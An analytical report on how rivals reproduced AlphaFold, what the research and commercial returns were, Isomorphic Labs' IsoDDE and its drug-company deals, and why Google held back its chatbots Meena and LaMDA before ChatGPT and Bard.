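Nobody matched AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind published it. Baker's group came closest, working from what DeepMind had said at the contest. Its paper appeared on the same day as DeepMind's. OpenFold later reached the same accuracy, but its developers had DeepMind's paper and code to work from. Its main contribution was training code, which DeepMind had withheld and which let other groups retrain the system for their own purposes. Meta's ESMFold replaced the alignment of related sequences with a language model trained on proteins. This made it fast enough to predict more than 600 million structures, about three times as many as in DeepMind's database, but it was less accurate.

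AlphaFold 3 is a better test of how long DeepMind could keep a lead, because the company was trying to protect this one. Chai-1 appeared four months after the *Nature* paper and Boltz-1 six months after. Turning the pseudocode into a program did take months, as scientists had predicted in the protest letter, but a few months is a short lead in an industry that takes ten years to develop a drug. Rivals could also train on the same public archive of structures, and they needed no more computing than a start-up or a university group could obtain.

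Chai-1, Protenix, Boltz-1 and OpenFold3 are all free for commercial use, so a drug company that cannot use AlphaFold 3 has several alternatives. Boltz-2, which the MIT group released with the drug company Recursion in June 2025, also predicts binding affinity, which AlphaFold 3 does not. When DeepMind's break-up of the AlphaFold team became public in 2026, Randolph found that scientists were not alarmed, partly because outsiders had already reproduced and extended much of the work. The database and the prediction website are still running. If Alphabet still has a lead, it is probably in Isomorphic Labs' unpublished systems.

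### What researchers did with it

Hassabis said at the Royal Society that more than three million researchers have used the database. DeepMind says the AlphaFold 3 website has made over 8 million predictions. These figures measure how widely the tools are used, and a student who looked up one protein counts as much as a laboratory that depends on the database.

Counts of papers that used AlphaFold 2 also need care, because some include indirect links. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that more than 200,000 papers "incorporated elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methodology". *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study from the Innovation Growth Lab, which researches innovation policy, gives a similar estimate of 218,000. It followed chains of citations, so its total includes papers that cite a paper that cites AlphaFold 2. Nearly 41,000 of the papers had a direct link to AlphaFold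 2, and about 68% of those, or roughly 28,000, cited it for its methods.

In Innovation Growth Lab's *AI in science AlphaFold 2*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists, matched on their earlier careers. The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate but published only 2.5% more papers. DeepMind supported the study, though the paper states that Innovation Growth Lab kept full control of the methodology.

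Patents gave a rough measure of commercial use. Patents were 23–34% more likely to cite work that built on AlphaFold 2 than other work in structural biology, but the increase was similar for other recent advances in the field. By March 2025 the researchers had found 607 patents with a direct link to AlphaFold 2. *AI and science are colliding*, a later commentary from Innovation Growth Lab, called the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

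Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they cannot prove cause and effect. Well-funded laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold 2 first, and they would probably have produced more structures even without it.

Hill and Stein avoided much of this problem by comparing proteins instead of people. In their sample of 546,646 proteins, about 8% already had an experimental structure in July 2021, so AlphaFold 2 added little for those. It gave scientists a first structure for the rest. If the predictions were useful, research on the previously unsolved proteins should have grown faster after that date.

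After AlphaFold's release, publications on proteins whose structures had not been solved rose by 16–25% relative to those on proteins with known structures, and the gap had reached 35–40% by 2024. These figures exclude papers that only report a structure. The biochemist Andrea Pauli, for example, wanted to know how egg cells recognise sperm. AlphaFold's structure of a little-studied protein called Tmem81 led her team to suspect that it joined with two other sperm proteins to attach to the egg, and experiments supported the idea.

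Hill and Stein found that laboratories kept depositing new structures at about the same rate for nearly three years after the release, so predictions did not replace experiments. Scientists did start using AlphaFold to interpret their X-ray data, which is much easier with a similar structure as a starting model. For proteins with no close relative among the known structures, more than half of the X-ray structures with a reported starting model were solved from an AlphaFold prediction by the end of the period.

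Drug research showed no comparable gain. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether a small molecule binds to a protein, an early step in finding a drug, and found no shift by 2024 towards proteins with newly predicted structures. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret. A structure may also have little use until biologists know what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease, which takes years of work.

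*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) examined which experiments scientists chose to do, comparing proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence. New experimental structures rose by 41% for proteins predicted with high confidence throughout, and by 64% for those among them that already had an experimental structure. Many of the new structures showed the protein in a different shape or attached to another molecule, which AlphaFold 2 cannot predict well. But first structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and structures with entirely new folds became rarer.

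The 41% rise and Hill and Stein's flat total can both be right, because Mohnen and Gans measured a gap between well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins. That gap can open if scientists move from one kind of protein to the other without doing more experiments overall. The two studies' findings on unsolved proteins are also more consistent than they appear. A biologist can use a predicted structure to study what a protein does without solving the structure by experiment, which would produce more papers but no more first structures.

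Mohnen and Gans's results conflict with the Innovation Growth Lab's finding that AlphaFold 2's users produced more novel structures. Their evidence is stronger because they followed the same proteins before and after the release, while the Lab compared users with non-users, who may have differed from the start. If Mohnen and Gans are right, the public archive is gaining detail about known structures faster than it is adding novel ones, and developers of future protein models will have fewer novel structures to learn from.

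### What Google earned

None of these users paid Google for AlphaFold 2 or its database. DeepMind Technologies Limited, the laboratory's British company, reported turnover of £1,325 million and a profit of £174 million in its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, filed at Companies House, the UK's public register of companies. None of that turnover came from charging these users for AlphaFold 2 or its database.

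All of that turnover came from other Alphabet companies, which paid DeepMind for research. If Google pays DeepMind £100 million, DeepMind's turnover and Google's costs both rise by £100 million, and Alphabet as a whole earns nothing. Tax rules require the group to set a price that unrelated companies might have agreed on, but no outside customer has to accept it. The turnover therefore shows roughly how much research Alphabet bought from its own subsidiary, and the profit depends on the price the group sets.

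The year-to-year changes are just as poor a guide to demand. In 2024, the year of AlphaFold 3 and the Nobel Prize, DeepMind's turnover fell by £202 million while its profit rose by £61 million. Its costs had dropped because other Alphabet companies, which also employ all of its staff, charged it less.

Google probably gave up little revenue by Alphabet's standards. At a hypothetical price of $1 each, the 8 million predictions on the AlphaFold 3 website would have brought in $8 million, well under 1% of DeepMind's revenue. Licences for drug companies might have earned more. If 100 companies had each paid $1 million a year, Google would have collected $100 million a year, about 0.03% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of roughly $350 billion. Few companies would have kept paying once an equally accurate model was available free.

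### Indirect returns

DeepMind lost so little by releasing AlphaFold openly that a modest indirect benefit could have made the release worthwhile. The benefits usually suggested are recruits, goodwill from governments, and customers for Google's cloud business.

Recruitment is the most plausible of these. Scientists build careers on published work, and AlphaFold showed that they could do Nobel-winning research at DeepMind and publish it. DeepMind lists attracting and retaining talent among its main business risks, so even a few good hires would be valuable. But DeepMind also offered high pay and a lot of computing power. It is therefore hard to tell how many people came because of AlphaFold, or would have stayed away if Google had charged for it.

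DeepMind has good relations with the British government. In December 2025 Fortune reported on a partnership between them focused on science and clean energy, areas where AlphaFold is an obvious advertisement for the company. But the government would have had reasons to work with Google's London laboratory even without AlphaFold, and the partnership doesn't put DeepMind ahead of other AI companies, several of which have their own government agreements.

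The case that the release brought Google cloud customers is weaker. Running AlphaFold 2 takes a powerful graphics processor and about three terabytes of disk space for its databases. DeepMind tested the software on Google Cloud, but the licence lets people run it just as easily on Amazon's or Microsoft's machines. The free database of predicted structures also reduced the demand for computing, because nobody needs to pay to predict a structure they can download.

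DeepMind's behaviour in 2024 suggests that it cared about its standing with scientists. It had a commercial reason to keep AlphaFold 3's code private, but soon after scientists protested, it promised to release the code. It still kept its ban on commercial use, so there was a limit to what it would give up for goodwill.

### Bell Labs and Xerox PARC

Other large companies have paid for research that made money mainly for others. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947, and three of its researchers won the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for it. AT&T began licensing the technology widely in 1952, while the government was suing it for abusing its monopoly. The 1956 settlement forced AT&T to license its existing patents without royalties and largely confined it to telecommunications. Texas Instruments, Sony and later Intel built their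 businesses on the transistor. AT&T still benefited because transistors improved its huge telephone network, whereas Google's search and advertising businesses have no similar use for protein structures.

In 1973, researchers at Xerox PARC, the copier company's research centre in California, built the Alto, a personal computer with a mouse and a graphical display. Apple and Microsoft made far more money from those ideas than Xerox did. PARC also developed the laser printer, which earned Xerox billions of dollars. Xerox already made office copiers and had the sales staff and repair engineers to support a printer, but it had little idea how to sell a personal computer.

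AlphaFold was further from Google's main business than the Alto was from Xerox's. Google could have charged for predictions, but it had no experience of developing drugs, where protein structures could make a lot of money. Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs for drug development.

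## Isomorphic Labs: selling drug design instead of protein structures

Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded and still leads, sells designs for new drugs rather than predictions of protein structures. It designs some drugs for large pharmaceutical companies and others for itself. A patent can protect a new molecule for years, so copying threatens this business less than it threatened AlphaFold. But most of a drug's value depends on evidence that it works in patients, and knowing a protein's shape is a small part of obtaining that evidence.

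### From a target to a medicine

Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein whose activity researchers want to change. The route from a target to a medicine looks roughly like this:

| Step | What researchers need to find out | How much a predicted structure helps |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Whether acting on this protein would treat the disease | A little, by suggesting what the protein does |
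| Finding a hit | Which molecules attach to the target at all | A lot, by showing where a molecule might fit |
| Optimisation | How to make the molecule bind tightly, dissolve, reach the right tissue and do no harm | Partly, by showing how it sits in the protein |
| Preclinical tests | Whether results in cells and animals justify a trial in people | Hardly at all |
| Phase I trial | Whether people tolerate the drug, and at what dose | Not at all |
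| Phase II trial | Whether it seems to work in patients | Not at all |
| Phase III trial | Whether it works in a large group, compared with a placebo or an existing treatment | Not at all |
| Regulatory review | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | Not at all |

Finding a hit means searching among an estimated 10⁶⁰ possible chemical compounds (Fortune, 2026). Drug companies traditionally use robots to test between 100,000 and a billion of them, which can take years. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, wrote in 2026 that the company's software searches the full range of possible compounds in days, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 (*哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！*, 2026).

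A hit also has to bind tightly, or patients would need an impractically large dose. Chemists measure binding affinity with the dissociation constant, *K*d, which is the concentration of the drug at which half of the target molecules have one attached. A smaller *K*d means tighter binding. It depends on Δ*G*, the change in energy when the drug and the target come together:

$$\Delta G = RT \ln K_d$$

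Here *R* is a physical constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in Δ*G* makes the predicted *K*d wrong by a factor of ten, and a single weak bond between the drug and the protein can contribute that much energy. Two molecules can sit in almost the same position in a pocket but bind with very different strengths. This helps explain why entrants in the 2024 protein contest predicted position well but affinity badly.

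The target's structure gives even less information about toxicity. A drug often does harm because it binds to other proteins or because the liver turns it into something poisonous.

Most drugs that reach human trials then fail. The American trade group BIO studied trials from 2011 to 2020 and found that 52% of drugs advanced from Phase I, 28.9% from Phase II and 57.8% from Phase III. Regulators approved 90.6% of the drugs that companies submitted. A drug entering its first trial therefore had this chance of approval:

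0.52 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 7.9%

Phase II has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. If researchers chose the wrong protein, even a perfectly designed molecule will fail. Trials and review also took 10.5 years on average, so a company that cut design work from years to days would still wait about a decade.

### What IsoDDE predicts

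On 10 February 2026, the company announced the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE, a set of AI models that covers more of the design work than AlphaFold 3 does. Isomorphic Labs (2026) acknowledged in the announcement that "understanding biomolecular structures alone was not sufficient" for designing drugs on a computer. The company described four capabilities:

- Drug position: how a small molecule sits in a protein, including cases where the protein changes shape to fit it.
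- Antibodies: how an antibody attaches to its target.
- Binding affinity: how tightly a small molecule binds.
- Pockets: where on a protein a drug could attach, using only the amino acid sequence.

The test results are in a technical report, Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026). A news article, *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*, gives the main figures:

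| Test | Measure | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug position, least familiar cases | Success rate | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Antibodies, new complexes | Share of highly accurate predictions | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| Affinity, FEP+ 4 benchmark | Correlation with experiment | 0.85 | FEP+: 0.78 |
| Affinity, OpenFE benchmark | Correlation with experiment | 0.73 | FEP+: 0.72 |
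| Affinity, 2024 CASP targets | Correlation with experiment | 0.75 | Next best: 0.65 |
| Pockets | Precision and recall, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | P2Rank: 0.51 |
| Hidden pockets | Precision and recall, from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

The 50% comes from Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that groups pairs of proteins and small molecules by how closely they resemble the training data. IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's success rate on the least similar pairs. That improvement matters commercially because a drug company may want to target a protein that nobody has drugged before. Earlier models seemed to rely partly on memorised examples. When researchers altered a protein so that a drug could no longer fit, such models still placed the drug there with high confidence.

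IsoDDE had a smaller advantage on FoldBench, a more general benchmark, where it scored 76% for small molecules to AlphaFold 3's 65%. It still failed on half of the hardest cases in Runs N' Poses.

The affinity results may be more useful to chemists. FEP+ is a commercial program that uses a physics-based method called free energy perturbation. It simulates one molecule gradually turning into another, both in the pocket and in water, and calculates the difference in binding energy. This takes a lot of computing and normally requires an experimental structure, while IsoDDE is much faster and doesn't need one. A correlation of 0.85 means IsoDDE's predictions account for about 72% of the variation in measured affinity (0.85²), compared with 61% for FEP+. On OpenFE, the two performed almost equally well.

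Isomorphic's score on the CASP targets is weaker evidence than a contest result would be, because the company published it more than a year after the contest ended, when the measured affinities were no longer secret.

IsoDDE did poorly on hidden pockets, which open only when a drug binds, though it did find one in cereblon, a protein that helps the body dispose of damaged proteins. For 15 years scientists had believed that cereblon had one main place for a drug to attach, until a 2026 experiment found another. IsoDDE then located both sites from the protein's sequence, which is encouraging even though the experiment came first.

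None of these tests measured toxicity or what the body does to a drug. Isomorphic said it was showing only some of IsoDDE's capabilities, so it may have models for these problems too.

### What the company keeps secret

Isomorphic has been far more secretive about IsoDDE than DeepMind was about AlphaFold 2. It released 27 pages, mostly of results, and scientists outside the company cannot download the system. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, but added that "we know nothing of the details".

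Outsiders disagree about where the improvement came from. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had been trying to get access to drug companies' private protein structures, which would be hard for a university to match. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop the open model Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his team was still making gains with public data. Isomorphic's director of machine learning, Michael Schaarschmidt, told Endpoints News that the gains came from a "combination of everything", including changes to the model's architecture.

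The secrecy also makes the benchmark scores harder to interpret. *STORM* (2026), which describes another model for predicting affinity, leaves IsoDDE out of its comparisons. It explains that Isomorphic gave a cutoff date for its training data but not the contents, so IsoDDE's higher scores might reflect better data rather than a better method.

Isomorphic can profit from IsoDDE by selling drugs without showing anyone how the model works, because a drug on the market reveals its own structure but not the model that designed it.

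But rivals can still reach similar accuracy with their own methods. In July 2026, five months after the IsoDDE report, Aureka AI Research released OpenDDE, a model that companies can use for free. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) describes its accuracy as "IsoDDE-level", which is a slight overstatement. On FoldBench's antibody test, OpenDDE scored 70.0%, compared with 75.6% for IsoDDE and 47.9% for AlphaFold 3. Its developers trained it mostly on 400 graphics processors, which a well-funded start-up could afford but many university groups could not. Isomorphic's published lead on antibodies had mostly gone within half a year. Its lead on predicting affinity may last longer, because OpenDDE does not do this yet.

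### What drug companies pay

Isomorphic signed its first two large deals in January 2024. Eli Lilly paid $45 million upfront and Novartis paid $37.5 million, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Lilly also agreed to pay up to $1.7 billion in milestone payments, and Novartis up to $1.2 billion. These fall due only if a project gets far enough, for instance by entering a trial, winning approval or reaching a sales target. The two deals could bring in almost $3 billion before royalties, but only $82.5 million of that, less than 3%, was paid upfront.

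Novartis expanded its deal in February 2025. Johnson & Johnson signed one in January 2026 that covers several targets and types of medicine. On 19 November 2026 MSD, the American company known at home as Merck, signed a deal for small-molecule drugs against a single cancer target. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) reports that MSD will make an undisclosed upfront payment, followed by milestone payments and royalties if the work succeeds.

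MSD will supply data for IsoDDE and handle preclinical tests, trials, manufacturing and sales. It therefore owns most of what Teece calls the complementary assets, while Isomorphic contributes the molecular designs. Isomorphic can choose to pay part of a drug's development costs in return for higher royalties, which lets it take a bigger share of a drug that looks promising.

A milestone total can be very misleading without the odds and the delay. To estimate what the $2.9 billion from Lilly and Novartis was worth when they signed, multiply each payment by the chance of earning it, then discount it for the wait:

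$$\text{Value today} = \sum_i \frac{\text{payment}_i \times \text{probability}_i}{(1 + r)^{t_i}}$$

Here *t* is the number of years until the payment and *r* is the discount rate, which this example sets at 10% a year. The companies have not published how they divide the milestones, so the split below is invented. The example also assumes that a third of projects reach human trials and that half of approved drugs meet their sales targets. The other odds come from BIO's success rates.

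| Milestone | Total payments | Probability | Years until payment | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of Phase I | $100 million | 33.3% | 3 | $25.0 million |
| Start of Phase II | $200 million | 17.3% | 5 | $21.5 million |
| Start of Phase III | $300 million | 5.0% | 9 | $6.4 million |
| Approval | $800 million | 2.6% | 14 | $5.5 million |
| Sales targets | $1,500 million | 1.3% | 18 | $3.5 million |
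| Total | $2,900 million | | | About $62 million |

On these assumptions, the milestones are worth about 2% of their face value, which is less than the upfront payments. If IsoDDE got every project into human trials, the value would triple to about $186 million, still only 6% of their face value. Royalties could add much more, because a 10% royalty on a drug with $2 billion in annual sales would bring in $200 million a year, but they would depend on the same small chance of approval.

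### What investors pay

Investors have supplied far more money than these upfront payments. Isomorphic has announced three funding rounds:

- March 2025: $600 million, its first money from outside Alphabet. Thrive Capital led the round, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*.
- May 2026: $2.1 billion, again led by Thrive. The other investors Isomorphic Labs (2026) named included Alphabet, the state-owned Singaporean investor Temasek and the UK Sovereign AI Fund.
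- November 2026: $5 billion, led by Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, with "continued significant investment from Alphabet", in the words of Isomorphic Labs' press release (2026).

*AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) ranks Isomorphic's 2026 rounds as the two largest cash infusions in biotechnology that year. The company's three rounds total $7.7 billion, more than 90 times what Lilly and Novartis paid upfront. *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (pharmaphorum, 2026) estimates the company's value at $50 billion, though Isomorphic has not confirmed a figure.

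The $7.7 billion is investment rather than revenue, and part of it is Alphabet's own money. Investors receive shares in return, so Alphabet's portion of any future profit shrinks unless it buys enough new shares to maintain its stake.

A $50 billion valuation makes sense only if investors expect far more than design fees. Hassabis told Bloomberg that he wants "a platform to do hundreds of drugs a year" (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*). The US Food and Drug Administration has recently approved around 50 new drugs a year from the whole industry.

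Isomorphic plans to spend some of the new money on running its own trials, which would let it keep more of the profit from a successful drug. This plan risks repeating EMI's mistake with the CT scanner, but Isomorphic has reduced that risk by also working with established drug companies.

### No drug in human trials yet

As of November 2026, Isomorphic had not started a human trial. It had more than 20 drug programmes and had reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology, but had not published the data or named its first candidate.

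The company has already missed one target date. In 2025 Hassabis said it would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, as Reuters reported in *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). He later told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical work, according to Quartz (2026). In November 2026 he declined to give Bloomberg a new date, but said the company's regulatory submissions were on track and it would have more to announce in 2027. The end-of-2026 target therefore looks likely to slip too.

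A delay of a year or two is ordinary in drug development, and it does not show that IsoDDE's designs are bad. But it leaves investors with only benchmarks and unpublished laboratory results to go on. The blogger Philipp Dubach points out that Isomorphic leads on benchmarks while trailing other companies in the clinic. Three drugs from those companies show how varied the results have been:

- DSP-1181, from the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo, entered a trial in 2020 as a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The partners dropped it after Phase I.
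- Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, treats a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. In a 12-week Phase II trial with 71 patients, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. The trial was too small and short to settle whether the drug works.
- Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, came from a collaboration between Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger, the company that makes FEP+. Takeda bought it in 2023 for $4 billion upfront and announced success in two Phase III trials in December 2025.

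Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed is debatable, because its designers relied heavily on physics simulations. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that no regulator had yet approved an AI-designed drug.

Takeda paid almost 50 times as much for zasocitinib, a single drug with good Phase II results, as Lilly and Novartis together paid Isomorphic upfront for drugs it had not yet designed. Better design software helps a company get such results, but buyers pay mostly for evidence from patients.

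### A frontier AI advantage or a separate business?

Isomorphic could plausibly help Google in frontier AI. The company combines its simulation models with "proprietary agents that navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems", according to its November press release. Building these agents could teach Alphabet how to make general-purpose models useful to scientists, and Google might one day offer customers tools that OpenAI and Anthropic lack. A few successful drugs could also help fund Alphabet's AI research.

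This is still speculation, though. Isomorphic's customers are drug companies that want molecules, and there is no public evidence that the work has attracted users to Google's Gemini models, improved the models or made them cheaper to run. The upfront payments from Lilly and Novartis equal about 0.02% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. Isomorphic also has outside shareholders, who would expect Google to pay for any technology it took from the company.

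Alphabet currently seems to help Isomorphic more than Isomorphic helps Alphabet. It has funded the company from the start. In November 2026, when turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia was worrying some AI companies, Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic had "very secure compute pipelines". Alphabet designs its own AI chips, which presumably helps secure that supply.

Isomorphic is therefore best understood as a separate business that AlphaFold helped Alphabet enter. It may become very valuable, but a successful cancer drug would not by itself improve Gemini.

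## Google's chatbots before ChatGPT: caution and the search business

Google's researchers invented the Transformer in 2017, and by 2021 the company had built a working chatbot, LaMDA, without needing AlphaFold. LaMDA took about as much computing power to train as OpenAI's GPT-3, but the public could not use it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public almost four months later.

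Whether AlphaFold could have helped depends on why Google waited. If the company was missing some of the science, a laboratory that was good at breakthroughs might have supplied it. But if Google had the science and chose not to release it, another breakthrough would have made little difference. People who worked at Google say it waited mainly because managers feared what a chatbot might say and what it might do to the search business.

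### Meena

Noam Shazeer and seven other Google researchers introduced the Transformer in the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need", as SiliconANGLE's *Google rehires founders of consumer chatbot startup Character.AI* (2024) recounts. Google soon used the architecture in its search engine. Its language model BERT improved search results by helping to interpret queries, but users could not talk to it.

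Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google-owned YouTube, started a side project to build a chatbot that could hold a conversation about anything. Much of what is known about the chatbot's history inside Google comes from a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, which Fox Business reprinted as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

Google revealed the program, Meena, in January 2020. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. (Adiwardana is De Freitas, who used another of his surnames on the paper.) Meena was 1.7 times the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 and had 8.5 times as much training data.

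To test Meena, the team asked crowd workers whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations. The score is the average of the percentage of replies that make sense and the percentage that are specific. A program that only says "I don't know" or "ok" makes sense 70% of the time but is never specific, so it scores 35%. Meena scored 79%, 23 points above the existing chatbots in the test and 7 points below people.

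The team also found that this score was easy to predict from perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next piece of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of options the model is choosing between. Across eight versions of Meena, differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the conversation score. Researchers already knew they could lower perplexity with bigger models and more data, so they had a fairly clear path to a better chatbot.

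Outsiders could not check these results. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), which describes a rival system, notes that Google had released neither Meena nor its test questions. It adds that the people who chatted with Meena knew which program they were talking to, and some greeted it by name.

Google did not offer a public demonstration of Meena either. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) said that the team was still working on safety and bias, and that Google might share the model with researchers in the coming months. The team asked internally for at least a limited release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's safety and fairness principles, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020.

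Shazeer wrote a memo predicting that Meena could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. Google's leaders therefore had a warning, two years before ChatGPT, that chatbots could be very valuable and could threaten search.

### LaMDA

Shazeer joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. The team trained it on 1.56 trillion words, and half of the material was conversations from public forums (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*).

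The training took 57.7 days on 1,024 of Google's TPU v3 chips, the same kind that DeepMind used for AlphaFold 2. At the 56.5% utilisation the team reported, the total comes to:

1,024 chips × 123 × 10¹² operations per second × 4,985,280 seconds × 0.565 ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ operations

GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³. By this measure Google had caught up with OpenAI well before ChatGPT came out.

A model trained only to predict text will repeat what is in that text, including insults and falsehoods. To reduce this, the LaMDA team asked crowd workers to rate thousands of replies, then trained the model to predict the ratings. LaMDA wrote several candidate replies to each message, discarded those it rated as unsafe and chose the highest-rated of the rest. The team also trained it to check facts by drafting a reply, sending queries to a search tool, calculator or translator, and rewriting the draft using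 the results.

| Share of replies that were | Before this extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Grounded | 57.9% | 73.2% |

"Grounded" is the share of replies supported by known sources, counting only replies that make claims about the outside world. The safety test used conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model or raised sensitive topics.

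These were large improvements, but the remaining errors would have been a serious problem at Google's scale. If LaMDA had given 10 million factual replies a day, about 2.7 million would have had no support from a known source. Nearly one in 20 replies to provocative messages still broke the safety rules. Some mistakes were also hard to anticipate. In one conversation, LaMDA correctly said that the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had never landed on the moon, then said he had brought back moon rocks.

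Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that LaMDA was still far behind people on safety and groundedness, and they called their work a recipe for future products rather than a finished one. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who then worked at Google, remembers it more favourably. "LaMDA was genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT," he said on a podcast quoted in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. No published test compared the two at the time, so it is hard to say how close they were.

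In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented LaMDA at the company's annual conference. He played two recorded conversations in which it answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. De Freitas and Shazeer also wanted to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, a voice assistant with more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives would not approve a public demonstration.

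When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay but did not promise to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 to found Character Technologies, a start-up whose chatbots play characters such as Socrates. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

### ChatGPT and the hundred days

In September 2022 an interviewer asked Pichai who Google's competitors were. He named Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and TikTok, but not OpenAI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and millions of people had tried it within weeks.

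The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red". "I did not issue a code red," Pichai said the following March in Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), though he allowed that others at Google might have used the phrase in emails. He had asked teams to "move with urgency". The disagreement is mostly about who used the words, because Google clearly did change course. Quartz, citing a Wired investigation, reports that the company gave a team 100 days to build a ChatGPT competitor.

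Google also became less willing to share its research. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, told researchers to hold back their papers until Google had turned the work into products. He said OpenAI had kept up by reading Google's papers, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. Arrow had described this problem of weak appropriability in 1962, and Google acted on it more than five years after publishing the Transformer.

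Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release and one day before Microsoft was due to present a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, reported that Bard ran on LaMDA and went first to "trusted testers".

Google's advertisement for Bard included an answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. On 8 February, after reporters noticed the error, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8%, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value, equal to more than a third of its 2022 revenue.

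The mistake was probably not the only cause of the fall. Microsoft had shown its new Bing the day before, and investors were also reacting to the possibility that Google would lose some of its search business. Microsoft's demonstration also contained factual errors, but the company had a much smaller search business to lose.

Bard opened to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, 111 days after ChatGPT. Pichai warned that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). Reviews were lukewarm. Pichai told Hard Fork that Google had deliberately used a small version of LaMDA, and compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars.

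### Fear of what a chatbot might say

If Google delayed its chatbot out of caution, we would expect it to have held back other risky AI products, including ones that didn't threaten search. We would also expect its managers to have discussed safety before ChatGPT made the delay embarrassing, and Google to have released a chatbot once the chatbot had become safer.

There is good evidence that caution was behind Google's early refusals. Google cited safety and bias when it announced Meena in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT gave it a late start to explain. About four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company would not yet let people produce AI text and images in bulk without controls. *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) later quoted him as saying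 in that interview, "I don't think it would be responsible."

Google also held back products with little connection to search advertising. In May 2022 it described Imagen, a system that makes pictures from written descriptions, but declined to release it because of the risk of misuse. Executives also kept LaMDA out of Google Assistant, even though people mostly used the assistant for tasks that earned Google little from advertising, such as checking the weather or scheduling appointments.

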